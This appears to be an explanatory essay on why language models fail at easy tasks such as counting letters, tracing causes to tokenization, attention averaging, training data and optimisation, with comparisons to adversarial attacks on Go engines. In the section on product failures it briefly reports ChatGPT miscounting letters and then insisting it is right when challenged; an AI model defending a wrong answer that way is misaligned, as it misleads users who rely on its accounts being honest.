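# Architectural and representational causes of blind spots in broadly pretrained models

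## The question and the background it needs

In machine learning, a blind spot is a systematic failure on easy-looking inputs by a system that does well on most related ones. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have several blind spots, although they learn from enormous and varied collections of text. Hou, Hu and Zhang report in *SubTokenTest* (2026) that these models still miscount the letters in words. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a set of tests on handling text character by character, includes the task of returning the stretch of text at a given character offset in a document of a few hundred words. The task requires no understanding, but the best open-weight model tested scored 6.75%, and some scored zero.

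Go engines, programs that play the board game Go, also have blind spots. The best ones play far above human level, yet they lose to a simple strategy called the cyclic attack, which leads them to form a ring-shaped group of stones and misjudge its safety. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found the attack by training a second program to beat a Go engine (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

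These engines learn by self-play, that is, from games against themselves. The self-play-narrowness explanation is that they have blind spots because self-play shows them too narrow a range of positions. This would be surprising, because the opponent profits from every weakness, so training should expose the easy ones and remove them, and idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) replaced the engine's usual type of network with another and found that cyclic attacks still worked, so they suspected the training process. They suggest that an engine that only ever plays a copy of itself may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that fails on rings. If both sides misjudge rings in the same way, neither has a reason to build one, and the games contain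 few rings to learn from.

Language models trained on a large share of everything people have written still have blind spots, which suggests that narrow data isn't the only cause. Narrow data may still explain the blind spots of Go engines, since language models may fail for different reasons. Even broad training text contains few examples of some situations, so missing data may also contribute to language models' blind spots. But a blind spot alone doesn't show that a system saw too little data, so we need to separate the possible causes.

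### Four causes and a further factor

Data coverage is how much of the relevant range of situations appears in the training data. Input representation is the form in which the input reaches the network. A language model usually receives subword tokens, which are chunks of text often several letters long, instead of individual letters. Architecture is the network's fixed structure of layers and connections. The training objective is the quantity that training optimises, which for most language models is the probability of the next token. Adding the right examples closes a gap in coverage, but a flaw in one of the other three may persist however much text the developers add.

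Writers on the subject often use "architecture" to cover representation and training objective as well, and sometimes data. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, attributes failures at counting mainly to "architectural and representational limits". It includes among these how text is split into tokens, how position is encoded, and what the training data contain, and then recommends architectural innovation as the deeper remedy. But a separate program outside the network produces the tokens, and the training data are not part of the network's design. The survey is more careful about biases of judgement, where it treats the training text, the structure of the network and later training on human feedback as separate causes. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) similarly presents the reversal curse, the failure to recall "B is A"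 after training on "A is B", as a product of architecture, but also says that it occurs because one order is far more common than the other in training text.

A complete account of data and design would still leave out optimisation. Gradient descent, the training procedure, starts from random weights (the network's adjustable numbers) and changes them in small steps that improve the objective. Many settings of the weights may fit the same training data but behave differently on new inputs, so it matters which one gradient descent finds. It may also miss a good solution that exists. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) gives two rival explanations for a model's failure, that either the path to the solution is too rugged for gradient descent or no setting of the weights computes the right answer.

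The standard example is parity, the question whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. A function's sensitivity on a given input is the number of single-bit flips that would change its output. Parity on N bits has sensitivity N on every input, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Majority, the question whether there are more ones than zeros, has sensitivity zero on most inputs, because one flip matters only near a tie. Transformers, the network design that language models use, can represent parity but in practice fail to learn it. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with random weights will almost surely, once inputs are long enough, compute a function that has many inputs of low sensitivity. Parity has no such inputs, so the weights that would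 compute it fill a region of zero volume, which a random starting point almost surely misses. The theorem covers only randomly drawn weights, but in the paper's experiments training kept the same bias towards insensitive functions.

Good play in Nim, a game in which players take turns removing objects from heaps, also depends on a parity calculation. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that self-play engines have increasing trouble learning Nim as the board grows, and attributes this to parity. So even a failure after self-play does not necessarily come from training on a narrow range of positions.

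### One sentence through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict what comes next. In the sentence "The dogs bark at night", for example, the model would have to predict "night" from "The dogs bark at".

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. One tokenizer might have "dogs" as a single entry, while another might split it into "dog" and "s", an example from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025). With the second tokenizer, "The dogs bark at night" might become six tokens: The, dog, s, bark, at, night. Developers build the vocabulary before they train the model, usually by running an algorithm over a sample of text. A common one, byte-pair encoding, keeps merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols until the vocabulary is full. The input representation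 therefore also depends partly on data, though on a different sample and at an earlier stage.

Each token has a number that picks out a row in a table. That row, the token's embedding, is a list of numbers (896 of them in one small model, Qwen2-0.5B) and is all the network receives. The embedding for "dog" doesn't spell out the letters d-o-g. Each token stands for a known string, and a model could in principle store the letters of every token, as *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out, but it has to learn them.

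The six vectors now pass through a stack of layers, 24 in Qwen2-0.5B. In each layer, attention mixes information between positions. From its current vector, every position computes three new ones: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query stands for what the position looks for, the key for what it offers as a match, and the value for what it passes on. The weight that position i gives to position j is

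w(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where d is the length of the query and key vectors and the sum runs over every position m that i may draw on. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the output at position i is the average of the values under those weights. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, describes the whole operation as mixing with learned proportions, where the proportions depend on the content of the text.

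The causal mask restricts position i to drawing on itself and earlier positions. At "bark", the fourth token, the sum covers "The", "dog", "s" and "bark", but not "at" or "night". At "The", it covers only "The". Information can therefore flow only from left to right through the sentence.

Attention adds its output to the existing vector instead of replacing it, so the new vector is x + attention(x). This residual connection lets a token's own information skip the mixing and reach the next layer intact. According to Lee, this helps because repeated mixing tends to make all the vectors alike, and adding the original vector slows that down. A small feed-forward network, with its own residual connection, then transforms each position separately.

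Nothing described so far marks the order of the earlier tokens, so the key for "dog" would be the same in second place as in fifth. Positional encoding adds this information. The usual kind, RoPE, rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. When the network multiplies a rotated query by a rotated key, the angles affect the result only through their difference, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens as well as on their content.

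After the last layer, the network turns the vector at each position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If it gave "night" a probability of 0.25 after "The dogs bark at", the loss is about 1.39; at 0.5 it would be 0.69. In the same pass, the sentence also trains the model to predict "dog" from "The", "s" from "The dog" and so on. This works only because of the causal mask, without which the position that has to predict "night" could copy it. The mask is part of the architecture and the next-token loss is part of the objective, but they are used together, which is one reason it is hard to tell which of them caused a failure.

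### The weights, the prompt and thinking

A trained model can draw on information in its weights and in the prompt, which is the text that the user supplies. Parametric knowledge is the information that training has stored in the weights. A model can use it to name the capital of France without finding it in a document. If the user asks who signed a letter in the prompt, the model can use attention to fetch the name from an earlier position.

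Models have different blind spots for facts learned in training than for facts given in the prompt. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a well-known failure of each kind. The reversal curse affects facts learned in training, while position bias makes models use facts in the middle of a long prompt less well. Data coverage also means something different in each case. For a learned fact, it means whether the fact occurred in the training text, how often and in what wording. A fact in the prompt need not have appeared in training at all, so coverage means whether training included enough cases of looking something up from that far back in the input.

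Thinking, the intermediate text a model generates before its answer, complicates both. A transformer passes through its layers once for each token it produces, so the depth of computation behind an immediate answer is fixed. Each thinking token is fed back in as input, so later steps can build on earlier ones. In theory, enough such steps let a transformer carry out any computation. Thinking can also move information from the weights into the prompt. For example, once a model has written out a word letter by letter, it can read the letters as separate tokens. A failure with thinking off is therefore evidence only about a single pass, and the same model may well succeed with thinking on. It may also still fail, since the low *SyntaxBench* scores cover models in more than one thinking mode.

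### What counts as evidence for a cause

The most direct of the four kinds of evidence on this question comes from changing one part of a model while holding the data fixed. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters with the same architecture, data mixture, number of training steps and starting weights, but gave each a different tokenizer. They then tested the models on easy questions, altering the text with typing errors, missing accents, unusual characters and similar changes. Accuracy fell by 17% on average with the most robust tokenizer and by 27% with the least robust. Model size made little difference. With the same tokenizer, models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters lost 26%, 26% and 22%.

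Even here, the models did not train on the same amount of text. Each trained on 100 billion tokens, but a token covers more text in some vocabularies than in others, so one model trained on about 100 gigabytes and another on 471. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore retrained four models on equal amounts of text, and found that the amount did not explain the differences in robustness. Such an experiment cannot give a result that holds for all data, because the harm a component does can depend on how much data the model has for learning to work around it. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) covers 123 models and 54 tokenizers, and found that the choice of tokenizer mattered most for the languages with the least training text.

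The reverse experiment changes the data and holds the design fixed. If adding suitable examples to the training set removes a failure, then the design can represent a solution and gradient descent can find it. The design may still have contributed to the failure, because a different one might have succeeded with the original data. The new examples may also fix only the cases they cover. In Go, Tseng and colleagues found that extra training on ring positions stopped the original attacker, but newly trained attackers still won with variants of the attack.

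*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) makes a looser comparison of the same type. The researchers trained small four-layer transformers from scratch on single tasks, and the models learned both majority and returning the item at a given place in a list. The researchers then gave these two tasks to five large pretrained language models, with a description, three solved examples and thinking off. At 128 items, none of the five reached the pass mark of 90% (after a correction for guessing) on either task. Because the small transformers learned both tasks, a limit that applies to every transformer can't explain these failures. But the large models differ from the small ones in size, tokens and objective as well as in data, so the comparison can't show which difference is responsible.

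Researchers can also examine a network before it is trained. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) gave a 24-layer Qwen2 model random weights and measured how strongly each position in a 2,048-token input influences the final position. The beginning and the very end had far more influence than the middle, and removing RoPE barely changed the pattern. Training data cannot have caused it, because the model had not been trained. The experiment does not establish whether the pattern matters after training, and Chowdhury does not claim that the bias is insurmountable or that influence in this sense measures how well a model retrieves facts. This method also has a narrower scope than the others, because an untrained network has no parametric knowledge and so measuring one cannot directly reveal a failure to recall stored facts.

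Finally, a mathematician can try to prove that a design cannot represent a solution. A valid proof is stronger than any experiment, because no amount of data or training can get around it. But these proofs concern simplified transformers, and usually address whether one network of fixed size can handle inputs of every length, whereas a real model only has to handle the lengths people use. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven such theories (six about what transformers can represent, one about what they can learn) with what trained models did. Theories that assume "hard" attention, in which a position draws on exactly one other position, predict that transformers cannot compute majority. Real attention takes averages, and small transformers learned majority easily. The theory with the best record, C-RASP, treats attention as counting over everything earlier in the text. It matched the outcome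 on 16 of 19 tasks for the small models and 12 of 17 for the pretrained ones, but it wrongly predicted that a simple lookup by content would be hard.

Predictions of failure came true more often than predictions of success. This is to be expected, because a proof that suitable weights exist does not guarantee that training will find them. A prediction of failure can also come true for the wrong reason. Several of the theories predict that transformers will fail at parity because they cannot represent it. The small transformers did fail, but they could not fit even their training examples, which Altabaa and colleagues take as a sign that the obstacle was optimisation.

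## How subword tokens hide letters

Language models receive subword tokens instead of letters, which certainly makes letters harder to access. This is the usual explanation for miscounted letters, but it is less clear how many of these errors tokenization causes, because models have learned a good deal about spelling that they fail to use.

### From letters to numbers

Most current models get their tokens from byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts with the single characters in a sample of text and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols, recounting the pairs after each merge.

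Suppose the sample contains "berry" five times, "merry" three times, "dry" twice and "her" once. The pair r-y occurs ten times, more than any other, so "ry" becomes the first new symbol. The words are now b-e-r-ry, m-e-r-ry, d-ry and h-e-r. The most frequent pair is now e-r, with nine occurrences, so "er" becomes the second symbol. Then er-ry occurs eight times and becomes "erry". The fourth merge joins b to "erry", which makes "berry" a single token, while "merry" stays in two pieces, m and "erry".

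To tokenize new text, the program splits it into characters and applies the same merges in the order it learned them. It would split "ferry" into "f" and "erry", although the sample never contained the word. The merges depend only on frequency, so the pieces need not match syllables or meaningful parts of words, and words that look alike can get unrelated numbers. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, "book" is number 3092 and "cook" is number 171691 (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025, *STOCHASTOK*).

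Suppose a model is asked how many r's are in "strawberry", and its tokenizer splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry". A person could count the letters, but the model receives only three numbers, one for each token. It has to use counts learned in training, one r for "str", none for "aw" and two for "berry", and add 1 + 0 + 2. If another tokenizer splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry", the sum becomes 0 + 1 + 2. In GPT-4o's vocabulary, "strawberry" with a space in front is a single token, so the model has to have learned the count for the whole word.

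Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves that this way of counting always gives the right answer. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the tokens, let κ(z) be the string that token z stands for, and let #ₐ(s) be the number of times the character a occurs in the string s. If the text is simply the tokens' strings joined end to end, then

#ₐ(κ(z₁)κ(z₂)…κ(zₙ)) = #ₐ(κ(z₁)) + #ₐ(κ(z₂)) + … + #ₐ(κ(zₙ)).

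The proof is short. Every occurrence of a lies inside exactly one of the joined strings, so adding up the strings' counts misses nothing and counts nothing twice. (This works for single characters only. The pair "wb" in "strawberry" straddles two tokens, and neither of them contains it.)

Because its vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the count of every letter in every token. For LLaMA3-8B, a mid-sized open-weight model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a table of counts for the 26 lower-case letters would have about 3.3 million entries, most of them zero. The model has about eight billion weights, so tokenization doesn't make exact letter counting impossible. Attention has a separate problem with adding over thousands of items, but a word has only a few tokens.

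A model has to learn which letters each token contains from its training text, and ordinary writing seldom spells words out. It can pick up hints from typing errors, acronyms, words in capitals (which usually split into different tokens) and the occasional spelling list. But it has to learn separately for thousands of tokens that they contain an r, while a model that read letters would have to learn what an r is only once.

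Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested how well four models of about seven billion parameters could spell. They showed each model three examples of words written with spaces between the letters, then asked it to write out single tokens of at least five letters in the same way. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% of its tokens correctly, and the weakest model, Amber, spelled 59% correctly. All four got the first letter right more than 94% of the time and did worse on later letters.

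The researchers also examined where the models hold this knowledge. They trained probes, small classifiers for recovering a fact from a network's internal vectors, to predict a token's letters from its embedding. For the three models with large vocabularies, the probes got the first letter right more than 80% of the time, but did progressively worse on later ones. The researchers tested the probes on tokens that were not in their training data, so the result suggests that embeddings have no general code for spelling beyond the first letter or so. The later letters became reliably recoverable only in deeper layers, from a little before the halfway point in LLaMA3-8B, as the model wrote the word out one letter at a time. These models have therefore learned much of the lookup table, but they produce its entries while spelling, and a model that has to give a count immediately can't spell the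 word out first.

### How well models do

According to *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026), most models of 2024 miscounted letters about half the time. SubTokenTest (Hou et al., January 2026) tests somewhat newer models in more detail. Its 1,700 questions cover ten kinds of task that depend on individual characters and involve little other reasoning. A model might have to write the complement of a DNA strand, hide the middle digits of a phone number or rebuild a text from a log of keystrokes that includes backspaces. In other tasks the characters form a grid, such as a Gomoku (five in a row) board where the model has to find a winning line.

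The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right on some of these tasks. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 generate thinking before they answer, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 do not.

| Task in SubTokenTest | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a word as someone types it, letter by letter | 90 | 99 | 86 | 95 |
| Rebuild a text from keystrokes | 0 | 100 | 0 | 94 |
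| Convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 32 | 97 | 77 | 85 |
| Hide digits in sensitive numbers | 59 | 98 | 54 | 96 |
| Restore text with look-alike characters | 79 | 91 | 70 | 77 |
| Find diagonal lines in Gomoku | 34 | 94 | 30 | 81 |
| Encode and decode Morse and Caesar ciphers | 25 | 40 | 30 | 43 |

Without a thinking step, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 could usually spell out a word's letters in order, but neither got any keystroke logs right. The thinking models did much better because they split the tokens up themselves. Hou and colleagues, for example, show DeepSeek-R1 copying out a Gomoku board character by character.

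This takes a lot of text. On Gomoku, GPT-4 used an average of 472 tokens per question and GPT-5 used 11,618. On a task that asks for the differences between two small grids of symbols, the averages were 79 and 6,624. The ciphers were still hard. GPT-5's answers were on average 96% similar to the correct ones, or roughly one error in every 25 characters, but a single error in a long message makes the whole answer wrong. Thinking also didn't reliably help models draw tables with aligned columns. DeepSeek-V3 aligned 41% of its tables, compared with 36% for GPT-5 and 24% for DeepSeek-R1.

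GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in much more than thinking, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. OpenAI's o4-mini allows a cleaner test because users can set how much it thinks. When Hou and colleagues lowered the setting from high to low, its score on diagonal lines in Gomoku fell from 97% to 42%, and its score on look-alike characters fell from 47% to 20%. Its average Gomoku answer shrank from 15,259 tokens to 2,310. On hiding digits, however, its score fell only from 88% to 86% with a quarter as many tokens, so on some tasks most of the thinking was unnecessary.

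Small models gained much less. Neither Qwen-2.5-7B nor a version of it that DeepSeek had trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 got any ciphers, biological sequences or keystroke logs exactly right. When the researchers forced the second model to think for a fixed number of tokens on the biological sequences, its answers improved up to about 2,000 tokens and then got worse. Writing a word out helps only if the model spells it correctly and then keeps track of its place in the word.

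The newest model in SubTokenTest, GPT-5, is more than a year old. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models more broadly, on 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four variants. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a whole group. The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

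These scores combine letter counting with many other tasks, such as counting mugs in a photograph, so they don't give an error rate for letter counting alone. But 73% of the wrong answers involved reading an image, so letter counting can account for only part of the remaining 27%. Extra thinking helped much more with text and symbols than with images.

Everyday products still make the mistake. In June 2026, Yank-Jacobs reported that Google's AI search summaries found P's in the word "Google", and that ChatGPT miscounted the N's in the days of the week. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video from September 2026 in which ChatGPT miscounts the e's in a word and then insists that it is right. These cases don't show how often the error happens, because people rarely share videos of correct counts. They would fit with the o4-mini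 result if these products answered simple questions with little or no thinking.

### Whether tokenization causes the errors

SubTokenTest can't show how much of this is due to tokenization, because every model in it uses tokens. One way to test this is to put hyphens or spaces between the letters, so that each letter becomes its own token, and see whether the model counts them more accurately. Several groups have tried this and reached conflicting conclusions. Uzan and Pinter (2026), in *CHARBENCH*, attribute the conflict to the method, since the added characters make the input longer and less like the model's training text.

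Yank-Jacobs also doubts the explanation because "strawberry" is a common word, so a model should have learned its pieces well even if tokenizers split it in several ways. This is a good objection to the idea that models miscount because the tokens are rare in training text. Boman cites a study by Fu and colleagues (2024) that supports the objection, finding that the frequency of a word or token had little effect on letter counting. But a model can learn what a token means, what follows it and what it rhymes with from millions of occurrences, while seldom being trained on anything that depends on how many r's the token contains. Letter counting depends on how often the training text reveals a token's spelling, which needn't increase with how often the token occurs.

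Uzan and Pinter tested which unaltered words models get wrong. They drew 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from a large collection of text and asked seven models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, four kinds of questions about them. Two kinds asked how often a given letter occurs and how many different letters there are. The other two asked for the position of a letter's first or last occurrence. The models had to reply with only a number, so they could not spell the word out first.

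On average, the models were right 77% of the time about how often a letter occurs, but only 44% of the time about its first position and 32% about its last. GPT-4o scored 89%, 65% and 63% on the same three tasks.

The researchers then correlated correct answers with properties of each word. The number of tokens in a word hardly predicted whether a model counted a given letter correctly, though one might expect it to if tokenization caused the errors. The correlation was −0.05 on average and 0.01 for GPT-4o. Models did worse the more often the letter occurred, with a correlation between correctness and the true count of −0.31 on average and −0.34 for GPT-4o. The correlation with word length was −0.21 on average.

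When the task was to find a letter's position, the best predictor of GPT-4o's errors was instead the length of the token containing the letter (a correlation of about −0.25 for both first and last occurrences). The tokenization explanation predicts this, because the input omits a letter's position inside a long token. The pattern didn't hold equally for the weaker models. Averaged over all seven models, the letter's position in the word predicted errors on first occurrences better than token length did.

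These results are weaker evidence against tokenization as the cause of the errors than they look. The models received every word in the study as tokens, so the correlations can show only whether some ways of splitting a word are worse than others. If tokens hide letters about equally well however a word is split, the number of tokens won't predict errors, even if tokenization causes all of them. Splitting a word into more pieces also gives the model more numbers to add but makes each piece shorter and so easier to recall, and these effects could roughly cancel out.

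The link with the true count may also arise because most letters in a short word occur once. A model that always answered "1" would probably score well on the counting questions and would be wrong only when the true count was something else. Uzan and Pinter do report that the models tended to undercount. In their results, Mistral-7B also beat Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times its size, by ten points at counting a given letter but did worse at finding letters, which would be odd if both models were really counting.

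Other researchers have also found models guessing in this way. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen, Gemma and LLaMA models of two to nine billion parameters on 10,000 questions, with the correct answers split equally among 1, 2 and 3. The models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" to nearly everything, while the LLaMA models spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

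Yet the correct count was present inside the networks. Datta and colleagues trained linear probes to recover the number of times a letter occurs in a word, and tested them on words they had not been trained on. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers of every model, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. In Qwen2.5-3B, which the researchers examined more closely, probe accuracy was above 90% for single tokens in the early layers, so the network had combined the counts of several tokens with only a small loss. Probe accuracy dropped below 80% at the end of the question, where the model has to produce its answer.

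To follow the answer through the network, the researchers applied the model's final output step to the vectors of earlier layers, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. When the models answered incorrectly, the correct answer had weakened mostly in the last layer or two. The final layer of Qwen2.5-3B raised the probability of the model's default answer by about 30%, and that of LLaMA-3.2-3B by about 7%. The researchers conclude that late layers suppress a correct count that the model has already computed. They found the same pattern in the larger models and in versions trained to follow instructions.

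Part of this follows from the method. The averages cover only questions that the model got wrong, so the wrong answer had to be ahead by the end. The method doesn't force the gap to open so late, but a network may not settle on any answer until its last layers. A probe shows only that a trained classifier can extract the information, not that the model uses it for counting. Datta and colleagues had not yet tested whether further training or a change of architecture would reduce the errors.

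Even read cautiously, the probe results are evidence against the simplest tokenization explanation, that the model can't tell which letters a token contains. These models had much of the information but failed to turn it into an answer. Datta and colleagues call the failure structural, but the layers they blame learned their behaviour in training, and a transformer's design doesn't require a final layer to favour "1". A model trained on few questions about letters may learn little more than which answers are common.

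A string's familiarity also affects how much of its spelling a network represents. Hou and colleagues used similar probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and recovered letter counts best from ordinary words, less well from misspelled words, and worst from random letters. The network and tokenizer were the same throughout, but unusual strings tend to split into more tokens, so familiarity may not be the only reason for the difference.

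The best evidence that tokenization matters comes from an experiment that changes it. StochasTok, a method from Sims and colleagues, starts with the ordinary tokens of a training text. It repeatedly picks one at random and, where possible, replaces it with two shorter tokens from the same vocabulary that spell the same string. "Example" might become "exam" and "ple", and a later step might split "exam" again. By default, the method takes one such step for every ten tokens, so most of the text is unchanged. But over the course of training, the same word appears in many different splits, in contexts that make clear it is the same word.

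The researchers trained one 50-million-parameter model with StochasTok and another with ordinary tokenization, using the same architecture and text. They then trained both models further, this time with ordinary tokenization, on word games such as choosing the word with the most n's from "reason", "step", "continent" and "their". The StochasTok model quickly became almost perfect, while the other never reached high accuracy. The StochasTok model also handled a harder variant that required matching longer word fragments than in training, and it did no worse on standard language tests.

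StochasTok can also be added after ordinary training. A model trained normally for 30,000 steps learned the games almost perfectly after only 2,000 more steps with StochasTok, but not after 2,000 more with ordinary tokens. GPT-2, an older and larger model, also improved with StochasTok, though not to perfection.

Because the only difference was how the training text was split, the experiment shows that ordinary tokenization limited these models' performance, but not that it was the only cause of their errors. Boman makes the general point that when changing one stage of a system reduces errors, the system is sensitive to that stage, but other stages may still contribute.

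The successful models still received ordinary tokens when they played the games. A word that was one token for the normal model was also one token for them, so its letters were just as hidden, but they had learned from the random splits which letters it contained. The failure therefore came from hidden letters combined with training text that reveals too little about what tokens contain. Input representation and data coverage are hard to separate in this case, because each random split changes how a word is represented and also gives the model information about its spelling.

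This explains how the findings of Uzan and Pinter and those of Sims and colleagues can both be right. How well a model counts a word's letters depends little on how the word is split, but heavily on whether the model's training data included other splits of the same word.

The late-suppression result is harder to reconcile with the findings of Sims and colleagues. If a normally trained model already represents how many times each letter occurs, some further training on word games should be enough to teach it to use that knowledge, but it wasn't enough for their normally trained model. Size may explain the difference. Their models had between 50 million and a few hundred million parameters, while the ones Datta and colleagues probed had at least two billion. Very small models may fail because they never learned the spellings, and larger ones because they don't use what they learned. If so,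 random splitting would help large models less than it helped small ones. Sims and colleagues leave tests on larger models to future work.

Numbers used to have the same problem. GPT-4o's vocabulary gives 2, 20, 200 and 201 the token IDs 17, 455, 1179 and 667, which don't reflect how the quantities are related. In older vocabularies based on frequency alone, a common number might be one token and the next number two, so the columns of a sum didn't line up. Hou and colleagues cite Singh and Strouse (2024), among others, as finding that multi-digit tokens made the leading models of the time worse at arithmetic. Developers have since largely solved this by giving digit tokens a fixed length, often one digit or three. Sims and colleagues reproduced the problem in small models trained to add. With ordinary tokens, accuracy rose slowly, as if the model were memorising one sum after another. With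 one token per digit, accuracy became almost perfect, but only on questions that were also split into single digits. The StochasTok model became almost perfect however the question was split.

A more drastic remedy is to drop subword tokens and give the model bytes, the units in which computers store text. An ordinary English letter takes up one byte, so "strawberry" would arrive as ten separate symbols and the model would have no spellings to memorise. The drawback is that bytes require more computation. If a token covers four bytes on average, the text becomes four times as long, and attention makes about sixteen times as many comparisons because it compares each position with all earlier ones. Designers therefore shorten the sequence again inside the network. The Byte Latent Transformer of Pagnoni and colleagues (2025), for example, groups bytes into patches of varying length. According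 to Sims and colleagues, such designs are still more complicated than models with tokens and take more computation to run.

Hou and colleagues report that even models without a tokenizer struggle with tasks on individual characters, although they say this in a review of earlier work and give no scores. If they are right, a model needs to learn how to use the letters as well as have access to them. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on the majority task with one symbol per position and plenty of examples, and the models learned it easily. A byte-level model trained on ordinary text also has separate symbols, but its training data contains few passages in which predicting the next byte depends on having counted the earlier ones.

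## Why attention loses count over long inputs

Language models also miscount long lists in which every item is its own token, such as a row of a's separated by commas, so hidden letters can't be the cause here. In *The Position Curse* (2026), a Qwen3.5 model with four billion parameters counted lists of up to 20 items with 96% accuracy, and larger ones made no or almost no mistakes. Models fail when the lists get longer, and one possible cause is the way attention combines information.

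### Averages and totals

Attention returns a weighted average, and you can't tell from an average how many values went into it. The mean of ten fives is 5, and so is the mean of a thousand fives. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) proves the corresponding result for a transformer with neither positional encoding nor a causal mask. Such a network represents "10" and "1100" identically because half the digits in each are ones, and no later layer can restore the difference.

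A special start token gives the network a way round this. Suppose n identical tokens follow the start token, and the last position gives all n + 1 tokens the same weight. If the start token has value s and the others have value v, the output is

(s + n·v) / (n + 1) = v + (s − v) / (n + 1).

With n identical tokens, the start token's share is 1/(n + 1), so later layers could in principle work out n from it. But each extra token changes the share by less. Adding another token lowers it to 1/(n + 2), a relative change of 1/(n + 2), which is about 9% for the tenth token and 0.1% for the thousandth.

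Many models store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers differ by between 1/256 and 1/128 of their size, so the change from one extra token becomes smaller than this gap at between about 126 and 254 tokens, depending on the number being stored. The share first rounds to the same value for two consecutive counts at 189 and 190 tokens, where 1/190 and 1/191 both round to 172/32,768.

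The example assumes a single layer that weights all tokens equally, and a network that reads the count from one rounded number. These assumptions may not hold in trained models. Positional encoding gives a model some information about each token's position, and software can compute the average at higher precision. A model can also spread a count over many numbers, so that two counts that look the same in one number differ in another. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found this kind of code in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has to track the number of characters in a line to break lines at a fixed width. The model adds up token lengths and represents the total as a position along a curve through several dimensions, with different features active on different stretches.

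### What the proofs establish

The earliest formal results concern parity. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) first considers hard attention, which selects a single position. For any such transformer, fixing a small fraction of the input bits in the right way makes them draw nearly all the attention. The output then depends on only a constant number of the remaining bits, however long the input is. Flipping one of the ignored bits changes the parity but not the output, so the transformer must get some long inputs wrong.

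For ordinary softmax attention, Hahn proves that changing one of n symbols (other than the last) moves the final vector by at most a constant divided by n. The bound holds because attention averages over all n positions. If every attention score lies between −B and B, the numerator of a weight is at most e^B and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least e^(−B), so no weight exceeds e^(2B)/n. Two long strings with opposite parity can therefore produce nearly the same final vector. If small changes in that vector cause only small changes in the predicted probabilities, the model's loss approaches that of guessing as the input grows.

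A model that gives the right answer a probability of 50.1% still picks it, so this doesn't prove that the model will answer wrongly. Hahn notes that proving equally strong limits on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. Later work shows that softmax attention doesn't rule out counting in principle. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) built a transformer by hand that recognises parity perfectly. They also brought the loss as close to zero as they liked with layer normalisation, which rescales vectors to a standard size and can magnify tiny differences. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Kozachinskiy (2025) proves that softmax transformers can represent any property of token counts that polynomial inequalities can express, such as whether the number of a's exceeds the square of the number of b's.

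Barbero and colleagues compare a sequence with a copy in which the last token is repeated once more. If token vectors are bounded and the influence of positional encoding fades to zero with distance, the final vectors of the two sequences become arbitrarily close as the length grows. They call this representational collapse. Once the gap is too small for the model's limited numerical precision to represent, the model must give both sequences the same count, and at least one answer is wrong. The last token has to be the same in both sequences, because the residual connection would otherwise keep the final vectors apart.

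RoPE doesn't guarantee the fading that the theorem requires, because a rotation doesn't shrink with distance. But Barbero and colleagues still observed the collapse in Gemma 7B, which uses RoPE. When they compared prompts that differed by a single extra 1, the gap between the final vectors approached the limit of machine precision at around 50 digits. The gap shrank more slowly when the digits varied. On a copying task, commas after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

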